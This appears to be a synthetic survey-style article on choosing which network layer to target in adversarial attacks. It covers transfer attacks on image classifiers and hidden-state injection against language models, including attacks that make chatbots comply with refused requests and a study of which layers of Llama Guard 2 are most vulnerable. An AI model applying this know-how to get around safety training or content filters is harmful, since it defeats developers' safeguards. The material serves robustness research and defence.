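# Choosing which layers to attack in adversarial attacks on language models

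## What does it mean to attack a particular layer?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change, usually a small one, that makes the network give a wrong or forbidden output. Most attackers target the final output by searching for a change to the input that raises the network's error. But a network computes in stages, called layers, and an attacker can target one of those instead. Research on which layer to target began with image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, and has since moved to the large language models behind chatbots. There, a successful attack may get a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have chosen the layer by following gradients, by comparing the internal workings of models, and by trying every layer in turn. Their results are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "attacking a layer"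 for three different operations.

### Layers, hidden states and gradients

A layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list, called the layer's hidden state (or its activation or representation). In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last gives a score for each category. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Each layer then computes a new hidden state for every token, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

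In a classical feed-forward network each layer replaces the hidden state before it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the computation inside that layer. The computation has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. The path that carries the old vector past a block unchanged is a skip connection. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer has added stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A disturbance that enters at layer 5 can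 therefore still be present at layer 30, and every block in between has had a chance to react to it. This makes "the layer where the attack happens" a less tidy notion in a transformer than in a network that overwrites its hidden state each time.

Attackers find their changes mostly by using gradients. The gradient of the error with respect to the input gives, for each input number, how fast the error would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing this gradient, starts from the error and works backwards, multiplying in one layer's derivatives at a time, so it also yields the error's gradient with respect to every hidden state. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state at layer $\ell$ with respect to the input. If the input changes by a small vector $\delta$, that hidden state changes by roughly $J_\ell\,\delta$.

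Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly visible change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and that the same altered picture can fool a second network trained on different data, which is called transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step attack that uses the gradient to move every pixel by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error. They explain that the attack works because these small changes add up. If a unit sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts its total by $\varepsilon m n$, which is large when there are many thousands of pixels, even though no single pixel has changed noticeably. In their best-known example $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an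 8-bit image file can record.

An attacker can't change a token slightly, only replace it or leave it alone. *HotFlip* (2017) used gradients to estimate which single replacement would do the most harm. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) compares this mismatch to the one an attacker faces when using one image classifier's gradients to attack another.

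### Three operations with one name

Attacking a layer most commonly means changing only the input, but choosing the change for its effect on the hidden state at one depth, the target layer. The attacker hopes the disturbance will carry through to the output. For example, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman et al., 2019) starts from an existing adversarial image and modifies it to push the hidden state at the target layer further in the direction the original attack had moved it.

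In an injection attack, the attacker leaves the input unchanged, adds a vector to the hidden state at a chosen injection layer and lets the remaining layers continue. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference between changing the input and changing the hidden state in two formulas. Let $\phi(x)$ be the hidden state for input $x$ and let $w$ be the rest of the network. Changing the input gives $w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$, and changing the hidden state gives $w\cdot(\phi(x)+\delta)$. In the second formula, $\delta$ can be any vector, including one that no real input would produce. For image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues injected at layers 1, 5, 7 and 9 of an 18-layer network. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are freely adjustable vectors placed in front of the embedded text.

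The remaining operation alters how gradients flow through a layer while the attacker searches for an input, but leaves the hidden state and the goal of the search unchanged. In a network with skip connections, the gradient contains one factor $(1 + \partial f_i/\partial z_{i-1})$ for each block. The 1 comes from the skip connection and the other term from the block $f_i$. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the block's term by a number between 0 and 1, so that contributions running through many blocks shrink the most. This changes the path of the search but not what the network computes. When one classifier supplied the gradients, the change raised the share of pictures that fooled a different classifier from about 36% to about 65%.

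These operations need different levels of access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attacker white-box if they know the whole system, black-box if they can at most send it queries, and gray-box if they are somewhere in between. Aiming at a target layer and altering gradients both require white-box access to some model, because the attacker has to read its hidden states or gradients. But the result is an ordinary picture or text, which the attacker can send to another model they know nothing about. The model that supplied the gradients is then called the surrogate.

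Injection requires control over the victim model's computation while it runs. Customers of a commercial chatbot can only send tokens, so they can't add a vector at layer 12. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) names two exceptions: systems that feed retrieved documents to the model as ready-made vectors, and models that place encoded images among the text tokens. Outside such cases, injection works only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that retraining was especially effective at restoring abilities that developers had tried to remove, so a well-chosen injection layer probably adds little to what someone with the weights can already do.

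Injecting perturbations into a model's hidden states is mainly useful for diagnosis. Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to hidden-state attacks also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks, so injection can help test how a model would handle attacks that nobody has written yet. Repeating the injection at each layer, as *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) does, also shows where a model is fragile.

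### Why aim at a layer at all?

An attacker with full access to the victim model can follow the gradient of the final error directly. If the network is smooth and the changes are small, targeting a hidden layer instead will not work better. The reasons for choosing a layer therefore apply only when the attacker lacks full access, the changes are large, or the network is not smooth.

The main reason to attack a hidden layer is to make the attack transfer to other models. Huang and colleagues observe that attacks built on one model nearly always do worse on others, and they take this as a sign that the attack fits the peculiarities of the first model too closely. Attacking an earlier layer may reduce this problem. They also note that a stronger disturbance to an image is easier to see, while the disturbance at a hidden layer can grow a good deal without visibly changing the image.

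Attacking a hidden layer can also require less data. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built universal perturbations, single patterns that make a model misclassify most images they are added to, by maximising the disturbance at one hidden layer. Their method needed 64 images, while an earlier one needed roughly 3,000 for similar results.

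The choice of layer also matters to defenders, who want to know where protection helps most. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to withstand injected disturbances. Injecting them at a single layer between 8 and 16 during training lowered the success of later attacks the most, while injecting them at the embedding or the last layers helped much less.

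### Vulnerability as damage per unit of change

To make these claims testable, we can provisionally define a layer's vulnerability as the damage that an attack on that layer does to the output, divided by the size of the change the attacker is allowed to make. Each part of this definition can be specified in different ways, and a small example shows how much these choices affect the result.

For example, a three-layer network might take two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as input. Layer 1 doubles the second number and outputs $(x_1,\ 2x_2)$. Layer 2 multiplies the first number by 10 and halves the second, giving $(10x_1,\ x_2)$. Layer 3 drops the first number and computes the score $6x_2 - 5.5$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". For the input $(1, 1)$, the hidden states are $(1, 2)$ and $(10, 1)$, and the score is 0.5, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may move the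 input a distance of 0.1 and tries to change the output of one target layer as much as possible.

| | Target: layer 1 | Target: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best input change | $x_2$ from 1 to 0.9 | $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 |
| Distance layer 1 moves | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distance layer 2 moves | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Score after the attack | −0.1 ("dog") | 0.5 ("cat") |

The hidden state at layer 2 can move five times as far as the one at layer 1, but moving it in that direction does no damage because it only changes a number that layer 3 does not use. Damage per unit of change is 6 for the attack on layer 1 and 0 for the attack on layer 2. Direction matters at layer 1 too, because raising $x_2$ to 1.1 would move the hidden state just as far but make the network more certain of "cat".

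Injection in the same network gives the opposite ranking. Reducing the second number of layer 1's hidden state by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3, and the answer stays "cat". The same change at layer 2 lowers the score by 0.6 and changes the answer. So layer 1 is the better target layer and layer 2 is the better injection layer, and calling either one "the most vulnerable" is incomplete without naming the operation.

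Real networks also show this gap between how far a layer moves and how much the output changes. Khrulkov and Oseledets measured how far a small change to the picture could push each of several layers of VGG-16, an image classifier. Patterns built from a layer that scored 6,283 changed the predicted category for 50% of pictures, while those built from a layer that scored 1,166 changed it for 52%. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that carry out intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. In those that handle images as well as text, replacing the vectors with zeros hardly affected accuracy, so a disturbance of any size there could have little effect.

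The effect of a given budget, the size of the allowed change, depends on the scale of the layer's outputs. Suppose all of layer 2's outputs in the toy network are divided by 10 and the weights that follow are multiplied by 10. Every answer stays the same, but layer 2 can now move by only 0.1, less than layer 1, and an injection of 0.1 there lowers the score by 6 instead of 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained certain networks to resist perturbations of hidden layers. The hidden activations became very large, which made the fixed perturbation small by comparison. Scaling the injected change to the typical size of the hidden state at each layer removes the most obvious distortion.

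How much stronger one attack looks than another can depend on the unit used to compare them. In a small language model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, but could do the same by injecting changes into about a twenty-fourth of one token's hidden state. Measured per token, injection is nearly two hundred times as strong. But a hidden state has far more adjustable numbers than a choice of token does, and when Fort accounted for this, the two methods were within a factor of two of each other in strength.

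Rankings also shift with the attacker's goal. If the toy network had a second output that used only the first number, layer 2 would be the right target for it and layer 1 would be useless. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that take sound, video and text through the sound alone, and found a similar shift. Layers 1 to 10 mattered most when the attack aimed at the model's attention to audio, and layers 11 to 18 when it aimed at attention to video. Rankings can also depend on the test inputs. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) studied Llama Guard 2, a language model that filters harmful content. On one collection of hateful text, it found the components that matter for ordinary inputs in layers 7 to 14 and those most vulnerable under attack in layers 0 and 1. The pattern did not hold on another collection.

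For classifiers the usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted category changes under attack:

$$\frac{|\{x \in X : \arg\max p(x) \neq \arg\max p(x+\delta)\}|}{N}$$

Here $X$ is the set of $N$ test inputs and $p(x)$ is the list of category probabilities. For each input, the fooling rate records only whether the answer changed. If the attacker's budget in the toy network is halved, the attack on layer 1 lowers the score only to 0.2. Neither layer's attack then changes the answer, so the fooling rate is the same for both, even though one of them moved the score most of the way to a change. A fooling rate should therefore be reported with its budget, as in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), where a single pattern reached 85% at a stated maximum size.

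Language models seldom choose from a short list of categories, so researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a human or automatic judge counts as producing the behaviour the attacker wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how easily this rate can mislead. An earlier study compared a method at 89% with another at 31%, but it counted a request as successful for the first method if any of 392 responses succeeded, and allowed the second method only one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

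Errors by the judge do further harm. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right on 80% of the responses from each. Because its mistakes lean in different directions, one system comes out at 60% and the other at 46%. The same thing could happen between two layers of one model. Injection at some depths may garble the text, and judges are known to take some kinds of hallucinated reply for compliance, so a layer can look weak merely because the broken output confuses the judge.

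## How was the layer chosen in attacks on image classifiers?

Researchers who attacked the hidden layers of image classifiers mostly chose the layer by trying many and keeping the best, and looked only afterwards for a property that could have predicted it. These attacks grew out of feature matching, in which the attacker alters one picture until its hidden state resembles that of another. According to *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019), Sabour and colleagues were among the first to do this. Sabour's group brought pictures of different categories very close together at a hidden layer while each kept its original appearance. But they had full access to the network, and their pictures rarely made a second network give the category they wanted. Huang and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Zhou and colleagues that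 avoided the choice of layer by enlarging the disturbance at all layers at once.

### Matching the features of another category

Inkawhich and colleagues turned feature matching into a method for transfer, which they called the Activation Attack. Suppose the attacker has a picture of a dog, $I_s$, and wants other networks to see a plane. They take a picture of a plane, $I_t$, and reduce the distance between the two hidden states at layer $L$ of the surrogate:

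$$J = \lVert f_L(I_t) - f_L(I_s) \rVert_2$$

Here $f_L$ is the part of the network up to layer $L$. The attack takes ten gradient steps to shrink this distance, combining each gradient with earlier ones to smooth out noise. It doesn't use the surrogate's category scores. The attack can transfer only if different networks learn similar features, so that changing the dog image to bring its features closer to the plane image's in one network does the same in another.

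Inkawhich and colleagues ran a layer sweep on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, to find $L$. Of the 23 positions tested in a DenseNet-121 surrogate, number 21 worked best, just before the final classifying layer. In VGG-19, the best was position 6 in a range from 0 to 14. The DenseNet attack made a ResNet-50 victim assign the chosen wrong category to 75% of pictures, compared with 43% for the best attack on the output. The VGG attack reached 56%, compared with 38%.

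For each surrogate Inkawhich and colleagues tested, the curve of success against depth had the same shape for both victims. An attacker could therefore find a good layer using two models of their own and then attack a third. But the best layer depended on what the surrogate had learned. When the researchers repeated the test with a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand categories, the best position moved from 21 to 7. The attack then fooled the victim on 81% of pictures, compared with 48% for the best output attack, but it produced the chosen category on fewer than 3%.

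They examined two properties of the surrogate that might explain why some layers were better to attack. At the best layers, hidden states were similar for pictures within a category and dissimilar across categories. Attacks on these layers also moved pictures far along the two main directions in which the data vary, while changing the pixels relatively little. Neither property was conclusive, since the layer with the clearest separation was not always the best one to attack.

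Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in their *Supplemental Material* (2019), then tried choosing the layer from these properties first, using networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Attacks on the layers they chose beat the output attacks on all the victims. For example, when transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, they had a fooling rate of 91%, compared with 83% for the output attacks. The researchers did not run a full sweep, so the experiment shows that the properties can lead to a good layer, but not whether it is the best one. They write that there is "no hard rule" for choosing a layer.

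Because a single picture of a plane represents planes in general poorly, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a small auxiliary network for each layer and category in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. Each network estimates the probability that a hidden state came from its category, and the attack changes the input picture to raise this probability for the target category. On ImageNet, the best layers were in the middle of all three surrogates, with average targeted success of 34% from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and only 2.3% from VGG-19.

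This time the auxiliary networks also suggested an explanation. Their predictions agreed little with the surrogate's output in early layers and closely in late ones, and the best layer to attack came just before the agreement rose sharply. Inkawhich and colleagues interpret this as the point where the features stop describing images in general and become specific to one network. The criterion is attractive because it can be applied without a victim model, but the evidence comes from three networks with one turning point each.

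The two attacks also show that a layer number means little without the method behind it. Both found position 7 best for a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, but the published layer tables place it at the end of the second of the network's four blocks for the Activation Attack and at the end of the third for the later attack. The attacks also had different objectives and measures of success. The Activation Attack's layer stood out for its fooling rate, and the later attack's for producing the chosen category.

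Attackers can also combine layers. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) chose sets of layers by greedy search, adding one layer at a time. When attacks built on a ResNet-50 surrogate were transferred to DenseNet-121, targeted success rose from 19% with one hidden layer to 39% with five. Adding the ordinary output error raised the one-layer attack to 40% and the five-layer attack to 58%, though attacking the output alone succeeded only 3% of the time. A ranking that scored each layer separately would have put the output near the bottom and missed its value in combination. The output error helps because attacking a middle layer doesn't reliably push even the surrogate to the intended answer.

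### The Intermediate Level Attack

Feature matching needs a picture or a model of the category that the attacker wants. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues needs neither, because it takes its direction from an ordinary attack on the output. It works as follows:

1. The attacker runs an ordinary attack for ten steps on the original picture $x$, which gives an altered picture $x'$.
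2. They record how far this moved the hidden state at the target layer $l$, which is $\Delta y'_l = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$. This vector is the guide.
3. They return to the original picture and search for a new version $x''$, within the same limit on pixel changes, whose own disturbance $\Delta y''_l = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$ extends as far as possible along the guide.

For the last step they minimise the projection loss

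$$L = -\,\Delta y''_l \cdot \Delta y'_l$$

The dot product grows when the new disturbance gets longer or points more nearly along the guide, so the search can trade one for the other. Suppose the first attack moved a hidden state of two numbers by $(2, 0)$. This guide's dot product with itself is 4. A disturbance of $(3, 1.5)$ points about 27 degrees away from the guide, but its dot product with the guide is 6, so the search ranks it higher. Huang and colleagues accept this change in direction because they reason that the first attack's direction transfers far better than random noise but is unlikely to be the best one for other networks.

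Another version, with separate terms for length and direction, did slightly better, lowering one victim model's accuracy from 27.5% to 26.3%, but the relative weight of the two terms had to be retuned for each model.

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an early version of the work, shows most clearly how much the target layer matters. Huang, Gu and colleagues built attacks on ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and measured how many CIFAR-10 pictures two networks still classified correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

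| Target layer in ResNet18 | Accuracy of ResNet18 (surrogate) | Accuracy of SENet18 (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first convolution) | 12.3% | 34.7% |
| 1 (normalisation) | 12.6% | 36.5% |
| 2 (first group of blocks) | 15.4% | 42.6% |
| 3 (second group) | 12.7% | 34.7% |
| 4 (third group) | 7.4% | 27.4% |
| 5 (fourth group) | 5.5% | 42.4% |
| 6 (final layer) | 6.0% | 43.4% |
| Ordinary attack only | 3.3% | 44.4% |

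Layer 4 is clearly the best layer to target when attacking SENet18. Targeting one layer later loses nearly all of the benefit, while targeting one layer earlier loses less than half. The benefit doesn't rise steadily up to layer 4, since layer 2 is worse than layer 0. The ordinary attack on the output is the strongest for fooling ResNet18 itself.

### The latest-peak rule

An attacker who can't test on the victim can't draw up such a table for it. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that uses only the surrogate. They ran ILA once for each possible target layer. For each run they then computed a disturbance ratio at every layer of the network, which compares the size of ILA's disturbance with that of the first attack:

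$$f(l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta y''_l \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta y'_l \rVert_2}$$

A ratio of 2 at some layer means that ILA moved the hidden state there twice as far as the first attack did. The ratio usually peaks at the layer ILA targets, but the peak disappears when that layer is near the end of the network. The rule is to choose the latest target layer that still produces a peak, which for ResNet18 is layer 4.

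The 2018 version's reason is that a peak shows the attacker can move the layer substantially, and a late layer has fewer layers after it to dampen the disturbance. Dampening is hard to reconcile with what Inkawhich and colleagues found using their auxiliary networks. Their attacks on early layers fooled victim models very often, though seldom into the intended category, and the researchers concluded that later layers amplify such disturbances.

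In the 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues give a fuller explanation, in which two effects favour later layers and one counts against them. The first effect is that the guide, which is the ordinary attack's direction, is better at later layers. They estimated a direction that fools many networks by building a perturbation that fooled all four of theirs, and the angle between it and the guide shrank with depth. When they used the shared perturbation as the guide instead, attacks on early layers improved most, as expected if the ordinary guide is worse there.

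The second effect concerns the decision boundary, the surface in the space of hidden states where the network's answer changes. ILA pushes in a straight line, which works best if this boundary is nearly flat. The boundary becomes flatter as fewer non-linear steps remain. At the last layer, the surrogate's boundary is exactly flat, but the boundary shared by most networks probably is not, so the attack fits the surrogate too closely. To test this, Huang and colleagues added three layers near the end of ResNet18, with or without non-linear steps between them. ILA's performance fell more slowly towards the end of the network in the version with the non-linear steps.

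The four test networks were ResNet18, SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, all trained on CIFAR-10. Each served as the surrogate, with the other three as victims. The rule gave the best layer for ResNet18, SENet18 and DenseNet121 when ILA started from an iterated gradient attack, a version of it with momentum, or the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. With ResNet18 as the surrogate and a Carlini-Wagner start, ILA at layer 4 lowered SENet18's accuracy to 41.7%, compared with 85.4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack alone.

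Much of this improvement is due to the weakness of the starting attack. The ordinary attack with momentum already brought SENet18 down to 33.8%, and adding ILA lowered this only to 30.6%. Even with ILA, the Carlini-Wagner attack was weaker against SENet18 than the momentum attack without it. A large gain from attacking a hidden layer can therefore mean that the first attack transferred badly, so gains from different starting attacks are not comparable measures of how vulnerable the layer is.

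For GoogLeNet the rule gave layer 9, but the best layer was 3 with the iterated and momentum starts. Attacking layer 9 left the victims' accuracies only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points higher than attacking layer 3. The two layers are far apart in depth, so the similar results suggest that GoogLeNet has more than one good place to attack. With a Carlini-Wagner start, the best layer was 7, 8 or 9 depending on the victim, and the rule's layer was at most about 7 points worse than the best. All the percentages reported for that start are multiples of 1/96, which would fit a test on 96 pictures. If so, a difference of 7 points is only seven pictures, and the sample is too small to tell neighbouring layers apart.

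Huang and colleagues also arrived at the rule by noticing a pattern in four networks, then used the same four networks to support it. Their 2018 version had chosen layer 7 for DenseNet121, although layer 6 was often slightly better. The rule is best regarded as a useful shortcut on CIFAR-10 that had not yet been shown to work on other data or larger networks. Researchers have since tried to rank layers without running a full attack at each one, for instance by using the singular vectors of the Jacobian, and others have applied ILA to text.

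### How the direction drifts

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, varied how long the first attack ran before ILA took over. The first attack alone transferred better the longer it ran, but as a guide for ILA it was best after about ten steps and got worse after that. They attribute this to the later steps fitting the surrogate too closely. Their method combines the directions from all the steps instead of using only the last.

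In ILA's final stage, a longer disturbance can have a higher dot product with the guide even if it drifts from the guide's direction, as the example with $(3, 1.5)$ shows. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, measured this drift in a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine between ILA's disturbance and its guide was about 0.90, close to the 0.89 in the invented example, where 1 would mean the same direction. This small drift made the attack weaker than a shorter disturbance pointing exactly along the guide. Their victim had the same early layers as the surrogate, which made the comparison clean but the attack easier than a real one on an unknown network.

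Shortening the disturbance and straightening it would not be enough, because there may be no permitted change to the pixels that produces the result. Li and colleagues instead merged the two stages. Let $h$ be the network up to the target layer and $g$ the rest. They search for the input change $\delta$ that maximises

$$L\!\left(g\!\left(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)\right),\, y\right)$$

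where $L$ is the error, $y$ the true category and $\gamma$ a number greater than 1. During the search, the later layers receive only a shrunken copy of the disturbance. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the real disturbance is $(4, 0)$, they receive $(2, 0)$. The search has to find a direction in which even the small copy raises the error, and the finished picture then produces a disturbance $\gamma$ times as long in exactly that direction. The name "perturbation decay" refers to this shrinking.

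Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 13 victims, including several vision transformers. The average fooling rate was 57%, compared with 47% for an improved version of ILA and 22% for the ordinary iterated attack. The choice of layer also mattered less. Attacking any of the first eleven positions, from the first layer to well into the third group of blocks, gave an average above 53%, and even the first layer beat the competing methods in their main comparison. The improved version of ILA did much worse at early layers, so the poor results at particular layers were partly due to the attack method.

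### Do early layers or late layers fail?

The work on these attacks looks for the best layer to attack. Researchers have also studied which layers are responsible when a network is fooled, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures until it resists them. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules. Starting from an ordinary network, they reset the weights on one side of a cut-off point, then retrained that side on attacked pictures while keeping the other side frozen. They also did the reverse, retraining parts of a resistant network on ordinary pictures. They then ran a new 200-step attack on each resulting network.

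On CIFAR-10, a network resisted attack only if its early layers had been trained on attacked pictures. Retraining the late layers on attacked pictures was not enough. In the reverse test, retraining the first two modules on clean pictures removed the resistance but barely changed accuracy on clean pictures. As the cut-off moved one layer at a time through ResNet-18, the first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains flattened after the first seven. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, by Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, used a different form of partial adversarial training and also found that early layers contribute most, although all layers contribute something.

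Which layers are important depends on the data. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Siddiqui and Breuel found that the middle modules were also very important. They suggest that larger objects require layers that cover more of the image, and that the first modules contain too few of the network's weights to make it resistant on their own. Their summary, that retraining only the early layers is necessary and sufficient, therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

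*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, seems to report the opposite. Its experiments used ResNet152, a much deeper network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack made the network give a wrong answer, the hidden states at early and middle layers still mostly indicated the right one. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports the same effect, using a simple classifier trained on each layer's hidden state. When the full network mistook a picture of a dog for a car, the features at the middle layers were still mostly dog-like.

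Four years earlier, Inkawhich and colleagues had seen something similar in ImageNet networks. An ordinary attack on the output raised the probability of the intended wrong category only in the last few layers of the surrogate, and barely raised it in any layer of the victim. They measured movement towards the wrong category rather than loss of the right one, but in both cases the change of answer became visible late in the network.

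These findings can both be true because "the layer is affected" can mean either that its hidden state is unlike that of any ordinary picture or that its hidden state already indicates the wrong category. Suppose the hidden state at an early layer consists of two numbers. The first is 3 for dogs and −3 for cars, and the second is 0 for all ordinary pictures. An attack leaves the first number of a dog picture at 3 but raises the second to 1, which no ordinary picture produces. A classifier that uses only the first number still classifies the picture as a dog. But if a later layer subtracts ten times the second number from the first, the result is −7 and the network classifies the picture as a car.

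Siddiqui and Breuel plotted ResNet-50's hidden states for clean and attacked images in two dimensions. The two groups differed clearly after the first block, and the differences grew until the groups hardly overlapped after the fourth. Such plots can exaggerate how far apart groups are, but three plotting methods showed the same pattern.

The example doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. Retraining the later layer to ignore the second number could repair the network in the example, but the same repair failed in the experiments. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacked features "do not permit consistent classification by subsequent layers". If the middle layers still contain the right answer, it is unclear why retrained late layers couldn't use it.

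The likely explanation is that Siddiqui and Breuel ran a new attack on each retrained network. The 2024 experiments measured what remained in the middle layers after an attack aimed at the output. Once the network relies on what remained, an attacker has a reason to target that, and the unchanged early layers still let the disturbance through.

A defence built by Fort and Lakshminarayanan came close to testing this. It combined answers from several hidden layers and used several versions of each picture at different resolutions. They reported that about 72% of answers on CIFAR-10 remained correct under a standard set of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) found that the defence mainly hid useful gradients from the attacker. Attacks adapted to it reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which has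 a hundred categories. This supports the view that hidden layers keep the right answer mainly when nobody is attacking them, but it doesn't isolate their role, because other parts of the defence may also have failed.

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (2024) reports that attacking one middle layer has limited influence on the category readable at other layers, both before and after it. Measurements by Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this influence depends on which layer is attacked. Their attacks on the earliest layers made those layers resemble the intended category but had less of this effect deeper in the network. Attacks on the layers that gave the best transfer raised the probability of the intended category throughout both the surrogate and the victim model.

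## How do gradients and sensitivity measures rank layers?

A layer sweep needs a full attack at every layer, so researchers have looked for ways to rank layers with less compute. Many of these methods measure how strongly the network responds to a small change. Choosing an injection layer only requires measuring how a change to the hidden state affects the output, while choosing a target layer also requires measuring how far a change to the input can move the hidden state.

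### The size of the loss gradient

Let $L$ be the network's error and $g_\ell$ its gradient with respect to the hidden state $h_\ell$. If an attacker adds a small vector $\delta$ to that hidden state, then

$$L(h_\ell + \delta) \approx L(h_\ell) + g_\ell \cdot \delta$$

If $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, the error rises most when $\delta$ points along the gradient, and the rise is $\varepsilon \lVert g_\ell \rVert_2$. For small changes, the length of the gradient is therefore the damage per unit of injected change. One backward pass gives this length for all layers.

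The attacker's limit may instead apply to each entry of the hidden state separately. The best $\delta$ then moves every entry by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error, and the error rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This can change which of two layers ranks higher. A layer with gradient $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ ranks above one with gradient $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ by length (4 versus 3), but below it by this sum (4 versus 6).

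In the cat-and-dog network, the gradient of the score has length 3 at layer 1 and length 6 at layer 2. Gradient size correctly identifies layer 2 as the better injection layer, but layer 1 was the better target layer. The chain rule explains why gradient size can't find it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = J_\ell^{\top} g_\ell$$

The left side is the same whichever layer $\ell$ is used on the right. If the gradient is larger at one layer than at another, a change in the input must move that layer less along the gradient's direction. In the example, a change in $x_2$ is doubled on the way to layer 1, where the gradient is 3, and reaches layer 2 unchanged, where the gradient is 6, so the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 6 in both cases.

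*Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a language model's whole list of output probabilities instead of the error. It measures their overall sensitivity to the hidden state with the Frobenius norm of their Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm limits how far the probabilities can move for a small change of a given length in the hidden state. But it also includes movements that leave the model's answer the same, which the attacker may not care about.

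### How far the input can move a layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets start from the input. They use the Jacobian to approximate how far a change moves the hidden state, and solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert J_\ell\,\delta \rVert_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The letters $p$ and $q$ specify how to measure size. A value of 2 gives ordinary length, 1 gives the sum of the absolute entries, and infinity gives the largest absolute entry. Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel, so they use $p = \infty$. The best direction is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector of the Jacobian, and the factor by which the Jacobian stretches it is the singular value.

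Khrulkov and Oseledets find it by power iteration. They start from an arbitrary $\delta$ and repeatedly replace it with

$$\psi_{p'}\!\big(J_\ell^{\top}\,\psi_q(J_\ell\,\delta)\big), \qquad \psi_r(v) = \operatorname{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\,r-1}$$

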